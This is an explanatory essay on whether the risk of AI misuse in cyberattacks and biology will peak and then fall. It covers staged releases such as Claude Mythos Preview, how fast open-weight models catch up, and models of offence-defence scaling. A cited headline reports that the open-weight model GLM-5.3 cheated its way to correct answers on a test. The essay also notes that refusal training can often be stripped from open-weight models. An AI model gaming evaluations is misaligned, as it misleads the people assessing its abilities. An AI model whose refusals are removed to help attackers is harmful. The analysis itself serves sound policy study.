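# Whether AI misuse risk is a temporary window that later closes

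## The claim that misuse risk will peak and then fall

AI helps both people who want to do harm and people who want to prevent it. Some AI developers and researchers expect the risk from deliberate misuse to rise, peak and then fall, either because defences catch up or because powerful AI systems under trustworthy control restrain attackers. Others think that attackers will keep an advantage in some fields, or that defenders will fall behind again with each new capability.

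Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, gave the clearest recent statement of the hopeful view. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that was unusually good at breaking into software. Anthropic did not put the model on general sale, but gave access to a limited group of industry partners and open-source developers so that they could start securing the most important systems before models of similar ability became common. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, the technical post that accompanied the announcement, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that language models would "eventually" help defenders more than attackers, but that the transitional period "may be tumultuous".

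Their argument is that attackers and software makers can use the same AI model to find flaws in code. Attackers can use those flaws to break in, but software makers can fix them before release, which leaves attackers fewer to find. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to make better use of these models in the long run, as defenders did with earlier bug-hunting programs. In the short run, they think attackers could gain more, especially if AI companies release their models carelessly. They describe the past twenty years of computer security as a fairly stable equilibrium, and they expect AI to upset it before a new, safer one forms.

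These are the views of people whose employer sells the models. In a comment titled *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the online-teaching company DeepLearning.AI saw elements of a publicity stunt in the restricted release, though it also expected defenders to come out ahead. Carlini and colleagues limit their forecast to software and make no prediction about biological weapons, where the argument about fixing bugs has no obvious equivalent.

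### Misuse, catastrophe and the cost of an attack

Misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause harm, as when a fraudster clones a man's voice and phones his grandmother to ask for money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped prepare, calls this "malicious use". Misalignment is a separate problem, in which an AI system pursues harmful goals of its own.

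Catastrophic misuse is misuse that could kill very many people or disable systems that a society depends on. The cloned voice that ruins one family falls short of this, but an attack that cut a country's electricity for several weeks in winter would qualify, as would the release of an engineered virus that spread like flu. Writers draw the line in different places. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), most people do not class cyber risks as catastrophic, though some researchers think cyberwarfare could credibly reach that level. Biological attacks meet the threshold more easily because, as researchers at Anthropic point out, a virus can spread far beyond its first target. The threshold matters because a reader who counts only mass death as a catastrophe could accept everything Carlini and colleagues forecast and still not know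 whether the risk that worries her will fall.

The offence-defence balance compares the money, time and skill an attacker needs to succeed with what a defender needs to prevent it. For example, suppose a £60 bicycle lock defeats every thief who does not own a £120 power tool. The thief must spend twice as much as the owner, so the balance favours the owner. If the price of the tool drops to £30, the balance favours the thief. AI can reduce the time and skill needed on either side.

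The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, an essay on AI and biotechnology, writes the offense-defense balance as a ratio, x:y, of the attacker's cost to the defender's. A ratio above one favours defence. The essay uses an invented war to show how little a single ratio tells us. Countryland must spend three times as much to seize half of Nationplace's territory as Nationplace must spend to hold it, so the balance is 3:1. If Countryland wants the whole territory, and Nationplace has too few people to cover it, the balance might fall to 1:1. If Nationplace attacks instead, and its attack costs a sixth of what Countryland would need for its defence, the balance is 1:6. Where either country might strike first, the essay multiplies the two ratios, 3:1 × 1:6 = 1:2, to get a "compound" balance that favours attack, even though Nationplace can defend itself cheaply.

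Better defences can also move the danger elsewhere. In the same example, Countryland builds walls along its borders, which raise its compound balance with Nationplace to 3:1. But a third country, Stateground, secretly holds contagious pathogens and has held back from using them only because it fears the disease would return to its own people. The walls remove that fear. If the balance between Countryland and Stateground is now 1:50, the geometric mean of the two balances is √(3 × 0.02), or roughly 1:4, so the system as a whole favours attack. The author offers averaging as one possibility and considers how best to combine balances an open question.

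Most misuse is simpler than this, because everyone knows in advance which side is the attacker. A lone terrorist with a pathogen has no territory for anyone to conquer. But the ratio still differs between targets. AI might make it cheap for a browser maker to fix flaws in its software, yet do nothing for a clinic whose machines nobody updates. A forecast that defenders will win can therefore be tested only if it specifies the attack, the attacker and the defender.

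### Four claims in one

The forecast that misuse risk will peak and then fall combines four claims, and each needs its own support:

1. A window opens. For some period an attack capability is widely available and the defence against it is not yet in place.
2. Risk peaks. The chance per year of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet, climbs during the window, reaches a maximum and turns down. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate.
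3. Something closes the window.
4. The residual risk is low. Residual risk is the yearly risk that remains after the window has closed as far as it will.

People often defend one of these claims and assume the others follow. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes a draft announcement of Mythos that leaked from Anthropic in 2026, which warned that coming models would exploit flaws in ways that "far outpace the efforts of defenders". If true, that establishes only that a window exists. How long it lasts depends partly on the adaptation buffer, the time between when a capability first appears in the most advanced models and when almost anyone can get it. There may be few catastrophes while the window is open, because someone with the means to cause one must also want to. Risk can also fall before the window closes, for instance if the police catch the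 few people who would cause harm.

The claim about residual risk is the easiest to overlook. The yearly risk could drop to half its peak and still be many times what it was before AI. Some risk can remain because software fixes protect only the computers they are installed on, and vaccines protect only the people they reach. Philosophers face the same question of how far risk will fall when they write about the "time of perils", the hypothesis that the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster is unusually high now and will later become very low.

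In Carlini and colleagues' account, the window closes as software makers fix flaws, users install the fixes, and laboratories develop vaccines and detectors. Limiting the damage from attacks also helps to close it. Bengio and colleagues list measures that stop an attack from succeeding, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, and others that limit the harm or speed recovery, such as contact tracing and offline backups. A country that can restore its hospitals' records overnight can keep an attack on them from becoming a catastrophe, even if the number of attacks never falls.

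The other route is aligned powerful AI, meaning AI that reliably does what its legitimate overseers intend and is capable enough to detect and stop attackers. Maturing defences have to succeed separately against each kind of attack, whereas such a system might suppress many kinds at once, including some that have no technical defence. But a system strong enough to police everyone would be a grave danger if it were misaligned, and its overseers could also misuse it.

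### Four paths for the yearly risk

The yearly risk could follow quite different paths depending on which of the four claims hold. The table shows four such paths, using made-up figures for the per cent chance of a catastrophe each year.

| Path | Start | Year 3 | Year 6 | Year 9 | Year 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single peak and fall | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Fall to a high residual level | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
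| Repeated peaks | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Steady rise | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.7 |

The rows are identical up to year 3, so someone living through the rise could not tell from the record which path the world was on. Later years would add only limited evidence, because at 1 per cent a year the most likely number of catastrophes in a decade is zero on any of these paths. Choosing between them therefore depends on arguments about mechanisms and on smaller attacks, which leave more data. The writers below do not plot such curves, but each reason they give fits one path better than the others.

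Carlini and colleagues lean towards a single peak and fall. So does the Bloomberg Opinion editorial *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*, which argues that AI lets defenders search old code that was once too expensive to inspect, and envisions a day when flaws are found and fixed automatically. It disagrees with Anthropic's researchers about the near term, however, and holds that defenders are already ahead, at least for now. Its "crucial window" is the time in which defenders can use that lead, so a temporary window can mean either a period when attackers have the advantage or one when defenders do.

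The main reason to expect misuse risk to remain high even after it falls is that good defences don't protect organisations that fail to adopt them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which examines the organisations slowest to improve their security, argues that an attacker who invests something gains the advantage over a defender who invests nothing, whatever the theoretical balance between attack and defence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly argues that many organisations struggle with basic security practices, that an attacker needs only one weakness, and that AI-driven attacks may move faster than human defenders can respond. On this reasoning, a small water utility would remain exposed even after the window had closed for a bank with a large security team.

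Misuse risk would peak repeatedly if new capabilities kept overturning the balance between attackers and defenders. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, come closest to this view, though they do not predict a series of waves. CNAS (2025) concluded that AI has so far helped defenders on balance, but that policymakers should not count on this lasting. One reason it gives is that the most capable models are becoming more expensive to run, which favors rich attackers, who can concentrate on a few valuable targets while defenders have to cover everything.

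Carlini and colleagues see no reason to think that AI's hacking skills will level off with Mythos Preview. If each generation of models finds flaws that the previous one missed, the new equilibrium they predict might keep breaking down. Their partial reply is that software has only so many classes of vulnerability. It is strongest for code that someone has already checked with a very capable model and weakest for the new code that people and AI systems write every day.

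Of the possible paths, a steady rise best fits a warning that Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gave in September 2026. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chismon thinks defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and that AI-enabled attacks will probably grow while automated defences struggle to keep pace. His argument gives a reason to expect risk to rise over the next few years, but leaves open what happens once defenders learn to trust their tools. Martin also notes that nobody has yet observed a rise in cyberattacks to match the record number of fixes that software makers have been issuing.

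Bengio and colleagues write that the balance between offensive and defensive uses of AI "remains uncertain". For cyberattacks, they say it depends partly on decisions about who gets access to models, what research receives funding and which standards apply. A lack of standards can favour attackers, for example, because power companies hesitate to install AI tools without an agreed way to check their quality, while criminals do not. For biosecurity, they cite a study which suggests that offence currently has the advantage and that AI may increase it.

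Even within Anthropic the forecast varies by field. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the present period a "rite of passage" in a January 2026 essay, which implies that the period will end. But in lines from the essay quoted by The Course Correct, he sees an asymmetry between attack and defence in biology and says only that new technology could conceivably shift the balance towards defence. That is much weaker than what his colleagues wrote about software three months later.

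### Temporary and permanent risks call for different policies

If the window will close, delay is valuable because defenders can use the time to make lasting repairs. Staged release, the practice of giving a capable model to vetted defenders before the public, lets them remove flaws before attackers obtain a similar model. The same reasoning supports spending on defence. The essay *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* describes differential technology development, which means steering research so that protection against biological threats advances faster than the means of causing them. Restrictions on access also look more acceptable in this case, since society bears their burden only until the defences are ready.

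If misuse risk never falls, delay only postpones the harm, and the case for lasting restrictions becomes stronger. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (August 2026) describes a plan of this kind from RAND, an American research institute. Biologists now share most of their data openly. The plan would create tiers of access so that only legitimate scientists could reach the datasets most useful to someone making a weapon. Axios notes that such limits could slow scientific progress. If the limits were permanent, they could keep slowing it indefinitely.

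Misjudging whether misuse risk is temporary does harm either way, but treating a permanent risk as temporary is harder to undo. A government making that mistake might let developers publish an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, with a dangerous biological capability. Bengio and colleagues stress that nobody can recall such a model once copies are in circulation. If a government instead treats a temporary risk as permanent, a legislature can later repeal the laws, but the mistake slows research and can weaken defence, because safeguards that refuse too many security questions also obstruct the people who repair systems. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei expects that some binding government action will be necessary but warns that regulations often backfire, especially where technology changes quickly.

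The Course Correct essay also objects to policies that rely on better defensive technology alone. It argues that such technology does not stop rival states from building weapons, and that reducing that danger takes alliances and institutions that can investigate and neutralise threats. These are slow to build, and a government could not sensibly dismantle them once the first wave of software repairs was over. Policies can also differ by field. A government could give software makers access to strong models for a few months before public release, and keep the most dangerous biological datasets behind a vetting process for decades.

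## How dangerous capabilities spread, and how long defenders have

A head start helps defenders only to the extent that they use it before everyone else gets the same capability. Recently, AI capabilities have spread in a fairly regular order. First, one leading company builds a model that can do something new, such as break into a simulated corporate network without human help. Rival companies match it, and the price falls. Finally, a developer publishes an open-weight model of similar ability, which nobody can then withdraw.

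In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when people can see what the most advanced ("frontier") models will soon let attackers do and when that capability becomes widespread. She was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into the models. She accepts their fear that a single AI-aided attack could kill thousands or millions of people, but doubts that anyone can keep such a capability scarce for more than a couple of years.

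Her reason is that training the best model costs more every year, while reaching any fixed level of ability costs less. A government can track who is building the most powerful system by watching the few companies with enormous computing clusters. But helping a novice attack a power grid takes a fixed level of ability, which gets cheaper to reach whatever the leading companies do. Toner compares this to a world in which bomb-makers need less uranium each year. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

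### Why the biggest developers arrive first

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why a capability can become common while the same large companies keep their lead. Better chips make computation cheaper, and better training methods get more out of each unit of it. These improvements have two effects. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of a given ability. The performance effect is that anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model than before. Large developers benefit from the performance effect too, so they tend to reach each new capability first, and others reach it later.

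Suppose a capability costs $160 million to train at first, and that cost falls to a quarter of its previous level each year. A group with $10 million can afford it after two years. By then, a company still spending $160 million can buy sixteen times as much effective computation as the group, so the group is still two years behind. In general, the lag in years is the logarithm of the ratio between the two budgets divided by the logarithm of the factor by which cost falls each year, which here is log 16 / log 4 = 2. If costs fell sixteenfold a year, the lag would be one year. Faster progress in efficiency can therefore shorten the defenders' buffer even if the leaders outspend everyone else by the same ratio as before.

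This arithmetic leaves out copying. Developers learn from each other's publications and can train on a stronger model's answers, so a follower may catch up sooner than we would expect from its budget alone.

### Sixteen days between the first developer and the second

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, is a corporate network of about 20 machines. An attacker must complete 32 steps in sequence to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A model that finishes the range has shown that it can plan and carry out a long attack by itself. But the range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so finishing it does not show that a model could break into a well-guarded company.

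Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete the institute's ranges from end to end, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* (2026). Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* (2026) reported in May that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April, was the second model to complete one of them. Going by these dates, Anthropic's public lead on that test lasted 16 days. The dates are a crude measure, since a company may use a model privately for months before announcing it. The institute took GPT-5.5's result as evidence that the jump in hacking ability was not limited to one family of models.

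Anthropic had expected many other companies to build models of this class within six to twelve months. That may still be a fair guess for many companies, but the first rival built one almost immediately.

### The price of the same skill

The best recent figures on what AI hacking costs come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), which compares models of similar skill but different ages. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, cost $15.17 per task on cyber tasks that it always solved. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released four months later, cost $6.12 per task on the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released about five months later, cost $0.28.

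The price of a fixed skill therefore fell by 60 per cent in one comparison and 98 per cent in the other, in less than half a year. Each comparison covers only tasks that both models solved every time, which are probably the easier ones. The comparisons also use the companies' advertised prices, but the institute ran the open models through other providers, so its real costs may have differed. On the long network attack, which was harder, DeepSeek V4-Pro was far cheaper per run than Opus 4.5 but did not get as far.

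Semgrep, which makes code-scanning tools, found something similar when it asked models to look for a common flaw, in which a program fails to check whether a user is allowed to see what they request. SC Media reports that GLM-5.2 found such flaws for about $0.17 each, roughly an eighth of what the leading closed models cost, and did slightly better than Claude. Semgrep's co-founder Drew Dennison warned against reading too much into this. He said Mythos was remarkable because it could turn a possible flaw into a working attack, not because it could find one, and in July 2026 he thought no open-weight model was close to doing that.

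### How far behind open-weight models are

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 a few weeks later. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Kumari gives the supporting results in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026). On ExploitBench, a test built from past flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 produced a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On another Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 per cent of tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had never succeeded.

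Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in how people see an open competitor. But other testers also put GLM-5.3 at the front of the open-weight field, though they disagree about how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

| Who measured | What they compared | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability across many tests | 4 months (6 on a stricter rule) |
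| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | just under 7 months for the best open model |
| US government testers, September 2026 | GLM-5.3's cyber ability | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on an index of cyber tests | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, calculated its general figure from the first five months of 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been clearly better. The gap averaged four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one. Epoch had earlier found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so by its measure the general gap has widened slightly.

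The gap in hacking ability seems to have narrowed. AISI found open models 6 to 10 months behind through most of 2025, but in July 2026 it put the gap at 4 to 7 months. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which does similar testing for the US government, also found GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports the American estimate that GLM-5.3 is about four months behind, while Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the October finding of six to seven months.

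Much of the disagreement arises because testers give models different tasks. Open models look closest to the leading models on short, self-contained tasks and further behind on long operations. GLM-5.2 typically stalled at around step 11 of the 32-step range. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did better in July 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026) reports that it completed the range in one run out of ten and averaged 17 steps, against 28.5 for the leading American models. In CAISI's testing on ExploitBench, it scored 32 per cent, against an average of 76 per cent for the American leaders.

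GLM-5.3 also looks weaker on long attacks than on ExploitBench. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) places it in a progression that closed models began with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, completed 9 of 10 scenarios in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical. An attack that disabled a country's hospitals would probably require the ability to sustain long operations, so the larger estimates may be the better guide to the catastrophic cases.

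Published tests may also make open models in general look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, from the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, because open models do worse on questions their makers have not seen. Epoch's four-month gap would then be nearly eight months. The paper adds that private tests can overstate the gap if the outside companies that host open models run them badly.

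For hacking, four to seven months is a reasonable working estimate of how long defenders have, though they probably have more time against the longest and most complicated attacks. This estimate can't be extended to biology, because AISI says its results cannot support conclusions about other capabilities. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer for models able to help novices make known pathogens had already begun.

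### After the weights are public

A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer watch for misuse, ban users or repair the model's safeguards, and people can often undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. AISI calls the resulting risk "persistent and irreversible".

However, releasing a model's weights does not make its capabilities available to everyone at once. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, too many for an ordinary home computer, so at first only people who own or can rent powerful hardware can run it. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year. Toner had guessed this would take a couple of years. A criminal with money may therefore get a capability after five months, and a teenager with a gaming computer several months later.

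### What staged release bought

Anthropic tried to use the buffer deliberately by releasing Mythos Preview in stages, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues say that the defenders who took part found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. OpenAI also reserves the strongest cyber functions of GPT-5.6 for members of a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. SC Media reported in July that GPT-5.6 had overtaken Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. The US government also issued an export-control directive on the latest Mythos versions and lifted it soon after.

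Z.ai chose a much shorter delay. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that the company would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened its controls. Z.ai used the time for tests with vetted security partners, then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) notes that this restriction was temporary, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI require organisations to register for their most cyber-capable models and have given no end date. In late October The Straits Times still described Mythos as restricted.

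About 4.7 months passed between the Mythos announcement and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. If Anthropic had published a model without safeguards in April, attackers and defenders would have gotten access to it at the same time.

No company can extend the delay by itself, though. A developer's restraint helps only until someone with fewer scruples releases a comparable model, and Anthropic could not make Z.ai wait. Early access could protect people outside the programme only indirectly, when a supplier sent them a fix, and they still had to install it, which many organisations do slowly. The delay also could not protect programs that nobody had written yet. Fasano and colleagues think GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious users can do, but they also note that defenders can use it, including those Anthropic never invited.

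### How long the window lasts

Defenders need to use a buffer for more than finding flaws. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. They sort measures by when they take effect. Some prevent a harmful use, as a law against selling stolen passwords might, some defend against it while it happens, and others remedy the damage afterward.

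They describe adaptation as a three-step cycle in which a society identifies and assesses a risk, develops a response and puts it into practice. They call a society resilient if it can carry out the cycle well. A delay in any step leaves people exposed for longer. For example, a company may write a fix for a software flaw in a day, but only after the flaw has gone unnoticed for a year.

The length of the window is a subtraction:

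**length of window = time to deploy the defence − adaptation buffer**

If a defence can be deployed within the buffer, the window never opens. Suppose, for illustration, that the buffer is 4 to 7 months and that a defence needs 18 months to reach nearly everyone who depends on it. Attackers would then have the capability for 11 to 14 months before the defence is complete. If the buffer is the 4.7 months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, the same deployment would finish in October 2027 and leave a little over 13 months of exposure.

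| Time to deploy (illustrative) | Window with a 4-month buffer | Window with a 7-month buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | none | none |
| 6 months | 2 months | none |
| 18 months | 14 months | 11 months |
| 5 years | 56 months | 53 months |

A longer buffer makes little difference when a defence is slow to put in place. Three more months of staged release shorten a five-year window by about 5 per cent, but if the defence takes only six months, they can eliminate the window entirely.

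Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Limited restrictions can slow the spread of a capability, and she considers the existing delay before open-weight models catch up valuable. Better forecasting can let defenders start work earlier. If testers could reliably say six months ahead that models were about to become good at attacking water systems, water companies would have those six months plus the time open-weight models take to catch up. Forecasting does not depend on a competitor's restraint, but it requires people to act on a warning about something that has not happened yet, when even a demonstrated capability may not persuade them to spend money.

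Toner worries that defenders could also lose this buffer if someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Attackers would have the new capability at once, and defenders would have no time to prepare. Dennison's experience at Semgrep makes this more plausible. The biggest differences in his company's tests came from the software around the model, which directs it to the parts of a program worth attacking, and anyone can improve that software without training a new model.

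### Why the subtraction repeats

The calculation so far covers only one capability. By the time GLM-5.3 appeared, OpenAI already had a model that outscored Mythos Preview on exploits, and in September 2026 it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one of them could match Astra between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its past measurements cannot predict whether open models will reproduce the most recent jumps. If they do, defenders will have to repeat the calculation for Astra before they have finished dealing with Mythos.

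In another example with invented figures, the windows overlap because a stronger generation arrives every 6 months, each spreads after 5 months, and each requires defenders to do something new that takes 18 months.

| Generation | First appears | Widely available | Defence complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | month 0 | month 5 | month 18 |
| 2 | month 6 | month 11 | month 24 |
| 3 | month 12 | month 17 | month 30 |
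| 4 | month 18 | month 23 | month 36 |

Each window still lasts 13 months, but the second opens in month 11, seven months before the first closes, and from month 5 onwards at least one window is always open. Defenders get a gap between windows only if they can deploy a defence in less time than the buffer plus the interval between generations, which here is 11 months. If they needed 9 months, they would be exposed from month 5 to month 9, safe for two months and exposed again from month 11.

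The table assumes that each generation needs its own defence. Sometimes one measure protects against several generations, and then the later windows may be much shorter or never open. For example, a hospital can turn on automatic updates or keep offline copies of its records. For the same reason, Toner recommends building defensive tools that improve as the best available models do. But she writes that she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, together with economic and political turmoil.

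## When more computing power favours defenders

Once attackers and defenders have the same AI models, the outcome depends on how much each side can use them. A software company has its product's source code, a security budget and probably more computing power than the criminals who attack it. If more money and computing power let AI find more flaws, the richer side should find more of them, and many people assume the defender is richer.

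### Why growth can help attackers first

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders increase their spending in the same proportion. If attackers always needed a fixed multiple of the defender's spending to win, the outcome would stay the same. An attacker who needs $3 million to beat a $1 million defence would need $6 million to beat a $2 million one.

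Garfinkel and Dafoe think this is often wrong, and give the example of a border wall. A wall along half a border is nearly useless because an invader can walk round the end, so doubling its length much more than doubles its value. France built the Maginot Line along part of its eastern border before the Second World War, and Germany invaded through Belgium instead. Cost was apparently one reason the French stopped where they did. Garfinkel and Dafoe find it plausible that France would have done notably better if both countries had spent twice as much.

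They call the general pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. At low spending, growth on both sides helps the attacker, who finds more gaps to exploit. At high spending the defender starts to run out of gaps to close, and further growth helps the defender. Four conditions together are enough to produce this pattern:

1. The defender wins wherever it has full coverage. A flaw that the software maker has found and fixed is useless to an attacker.
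2. The defender can cover everything if it spends enough.
3. At some lower level of spending, the attacker is likely to reach a point that the defender has left open.
4. The attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, and achieves something if it gets through anywhere.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Suppose a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor works 80 per cent of the time. On average, 2 missiles get through if the attacker fires 10, and 20 get through if it fires 100. More spending on both sides keeps helping the attacker, because the ship can't keep adding interceptors without them getting in each other's way.

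Some uses of AI may favour attackers even when both sides scale up. A scam email that has a small chance of fooling each reader does more damage as the number of emails grows, even if the filters scale up too. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave scams of this kind, terrorism and attacks with pathogens for future work, so applying their result for software to biology would require checking its conditions again.

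### A program with 1,000 flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe model the search for zero-days, software flaws that an attacker knows about but the software's maker does not. They assume that attacker and defender search independently, that no new flaws appear, and that each side's discoveries grow in proportion to its effort until it has found them all.

The last assumption is generous, since the remaining flaws in a program usually get harder to find. A small change allows for this. Let a program have 1,000 flaws, and let a side that spends effort x find each of them with probability 1 − e^(−x). Effort of 0.7 finds about half the flaws, effort of 3 finds 95 per cent and effort of 5 finds more than 99 per cent. The attacker can use a flaw if it has found it and the defender has not, so at equal effort the expected number of usable flaws is:

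**1,000 × (1 − e^(−x)) × e^(−x)**

| Attacker's effort x | Defender spends the same | Defender spends three times as much | Defender spends the same, but only 90% of the flaws it finds get fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86 | 70 | 87 |
| 0.7 | 250 | 62 | 275 |
| 3 | 47 | 0.1 | 138 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 105 |

If both sides search with equal effort, the number of flaws known only to the attacker rises to 250 and then falls. At the peak, each side has found half of the 1,000 flaws, and the defender has independently found half of the attacker's 500. Garfinkel and Dafoe's simpler version also peaks at a quarter of the total, so the height of the peak does not depend on how quickly searching gets harder.

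An advantage in computing power for the defender makes the dangerous period much milder but does not remove it. If the defender uses three times the attacker's effort, the peak is about 105 flaws and occurs when the attacker's effort is about 0.3. If the defender uses ten times the attacker's effort, the peak is about 35 flaws. If the attacker instead uses three times the defender's effort, the peak is about 470 flaws.

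An attacker needs only one usable flaw, so seven is still too many. To bring the expected number down to 0.01, both sides would have to reach an effort of about 11.5. That is only a little more than twice the effort that left seven, which is encouraging for defenders if the assumptions hold.

An article in War on the Rocks says the defender "will eventually discover every vulnerability that can be discovered", leaving the attacker nothing, but some fixes never reach users' machines. The last column of the table assumes that one in ten of the flaws the defender finds stays open because the fix is not installed. The number of usable flaws then settles at about 100, however hard both sides search. Tripling the defender's effort does not lower that number, because by then the defender has found nearly every flaw and those still open are mostly waiting for fixes to be installed.

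### What breaks the model

Programs change, and AI is helping people write them faster. Suppose both sides have reached an effort of 3, so attackers can use 47 of the 1,000 flaws. Programmers then produce ten times as much code with flaws at the same rate, while both sides only triple their searching. Effort per piece of code falls to 0.9, and attackers can now use about 2,400 of 10,000 flaws, even though the defender searches three times as much as before. Garfinkel and Dafoe say the long run would decisively favour defence if defenders could find most of their flaws faster than new ones appear.

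Developers can search new code for flaws before they release it, an advantage that the formula leaves out. If they remove a flaw at that stage, nobody's machine needs a fix, so the unfixed tenth in the last column of the table never arises. As Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* points out, this works only if developers use the latest tools.

The flaws may also be harder to exhaust than the formula implies. If half of the 1,000 flaws are easy to find and the other half take ten times the effort, attackers can use about 123 flaws instead of 7 when both sides' effort is 5, and still about 24 when it is 30. Each stronger AI model could have a similar effect, because both sides would be back near the start of the curve for the flaws it newly reveals.

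Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, argued in 2005 that attackers would probably never have found the flaws that defenders find. If he was right, defenders gain little by searching, and more searching on both sides strongly favours attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that the best study supports his claim without settling it. They add that their own model gives the same result when spending is low, because two people who each find 10 flaws out of 1,000 will rarely find the same one. His argument weakens only when defenders find a large share of all the flaws, which no one could come close to doing in 2005.

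Attackers can also concentrate on one program, while defenders must protect many, and the formula compares effort on only one. Suppose a company has ten times an attacker's resources and divides them equally among 100 programs. If the attacker puts its whole effort of 3 into one of them, the company's effort there is only 0.3, and the attacker ends up with about 700 usable flaws. If the company had known which program to protect, it could have put its whole effort of 30 there and left the attacker with almost no usable flaws.

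### Security as a contest of token spending

AI companies charge by the token, a small piece of text that a language model reads or writes. In 2026, some people argued that computer security was becoming a contest of token spending, in which a system is safe once its owner has spent more tokens looking for flaws in it than any attacker will.

Whether more computing power favours defenders depends mostly on whether the two sides find the same flaws. If they search independently and flaws are practically unlimited, having more computing power than the attacker helps the defender little. Suppose a system has a million flaws and each side finds 1,000. On average they share one, so the attacker can use 999. If the defender uses ten times as much computing power and finds 10,000, the attacker can still use 990.

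Lohn (2025), a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives a similar example. A strong defensive AI finds and blocks a million possible flaws and methods of attack, while a weaker offensive AI finds only a thousand. If both draw at random from a large pool, the attacker needs just one of its thousand to be missing from the defender's million. Lohn also considers the case where the stronger AI finds everything the weaker one finds and more. The attacker then needs an AI at least as good as the defender's.

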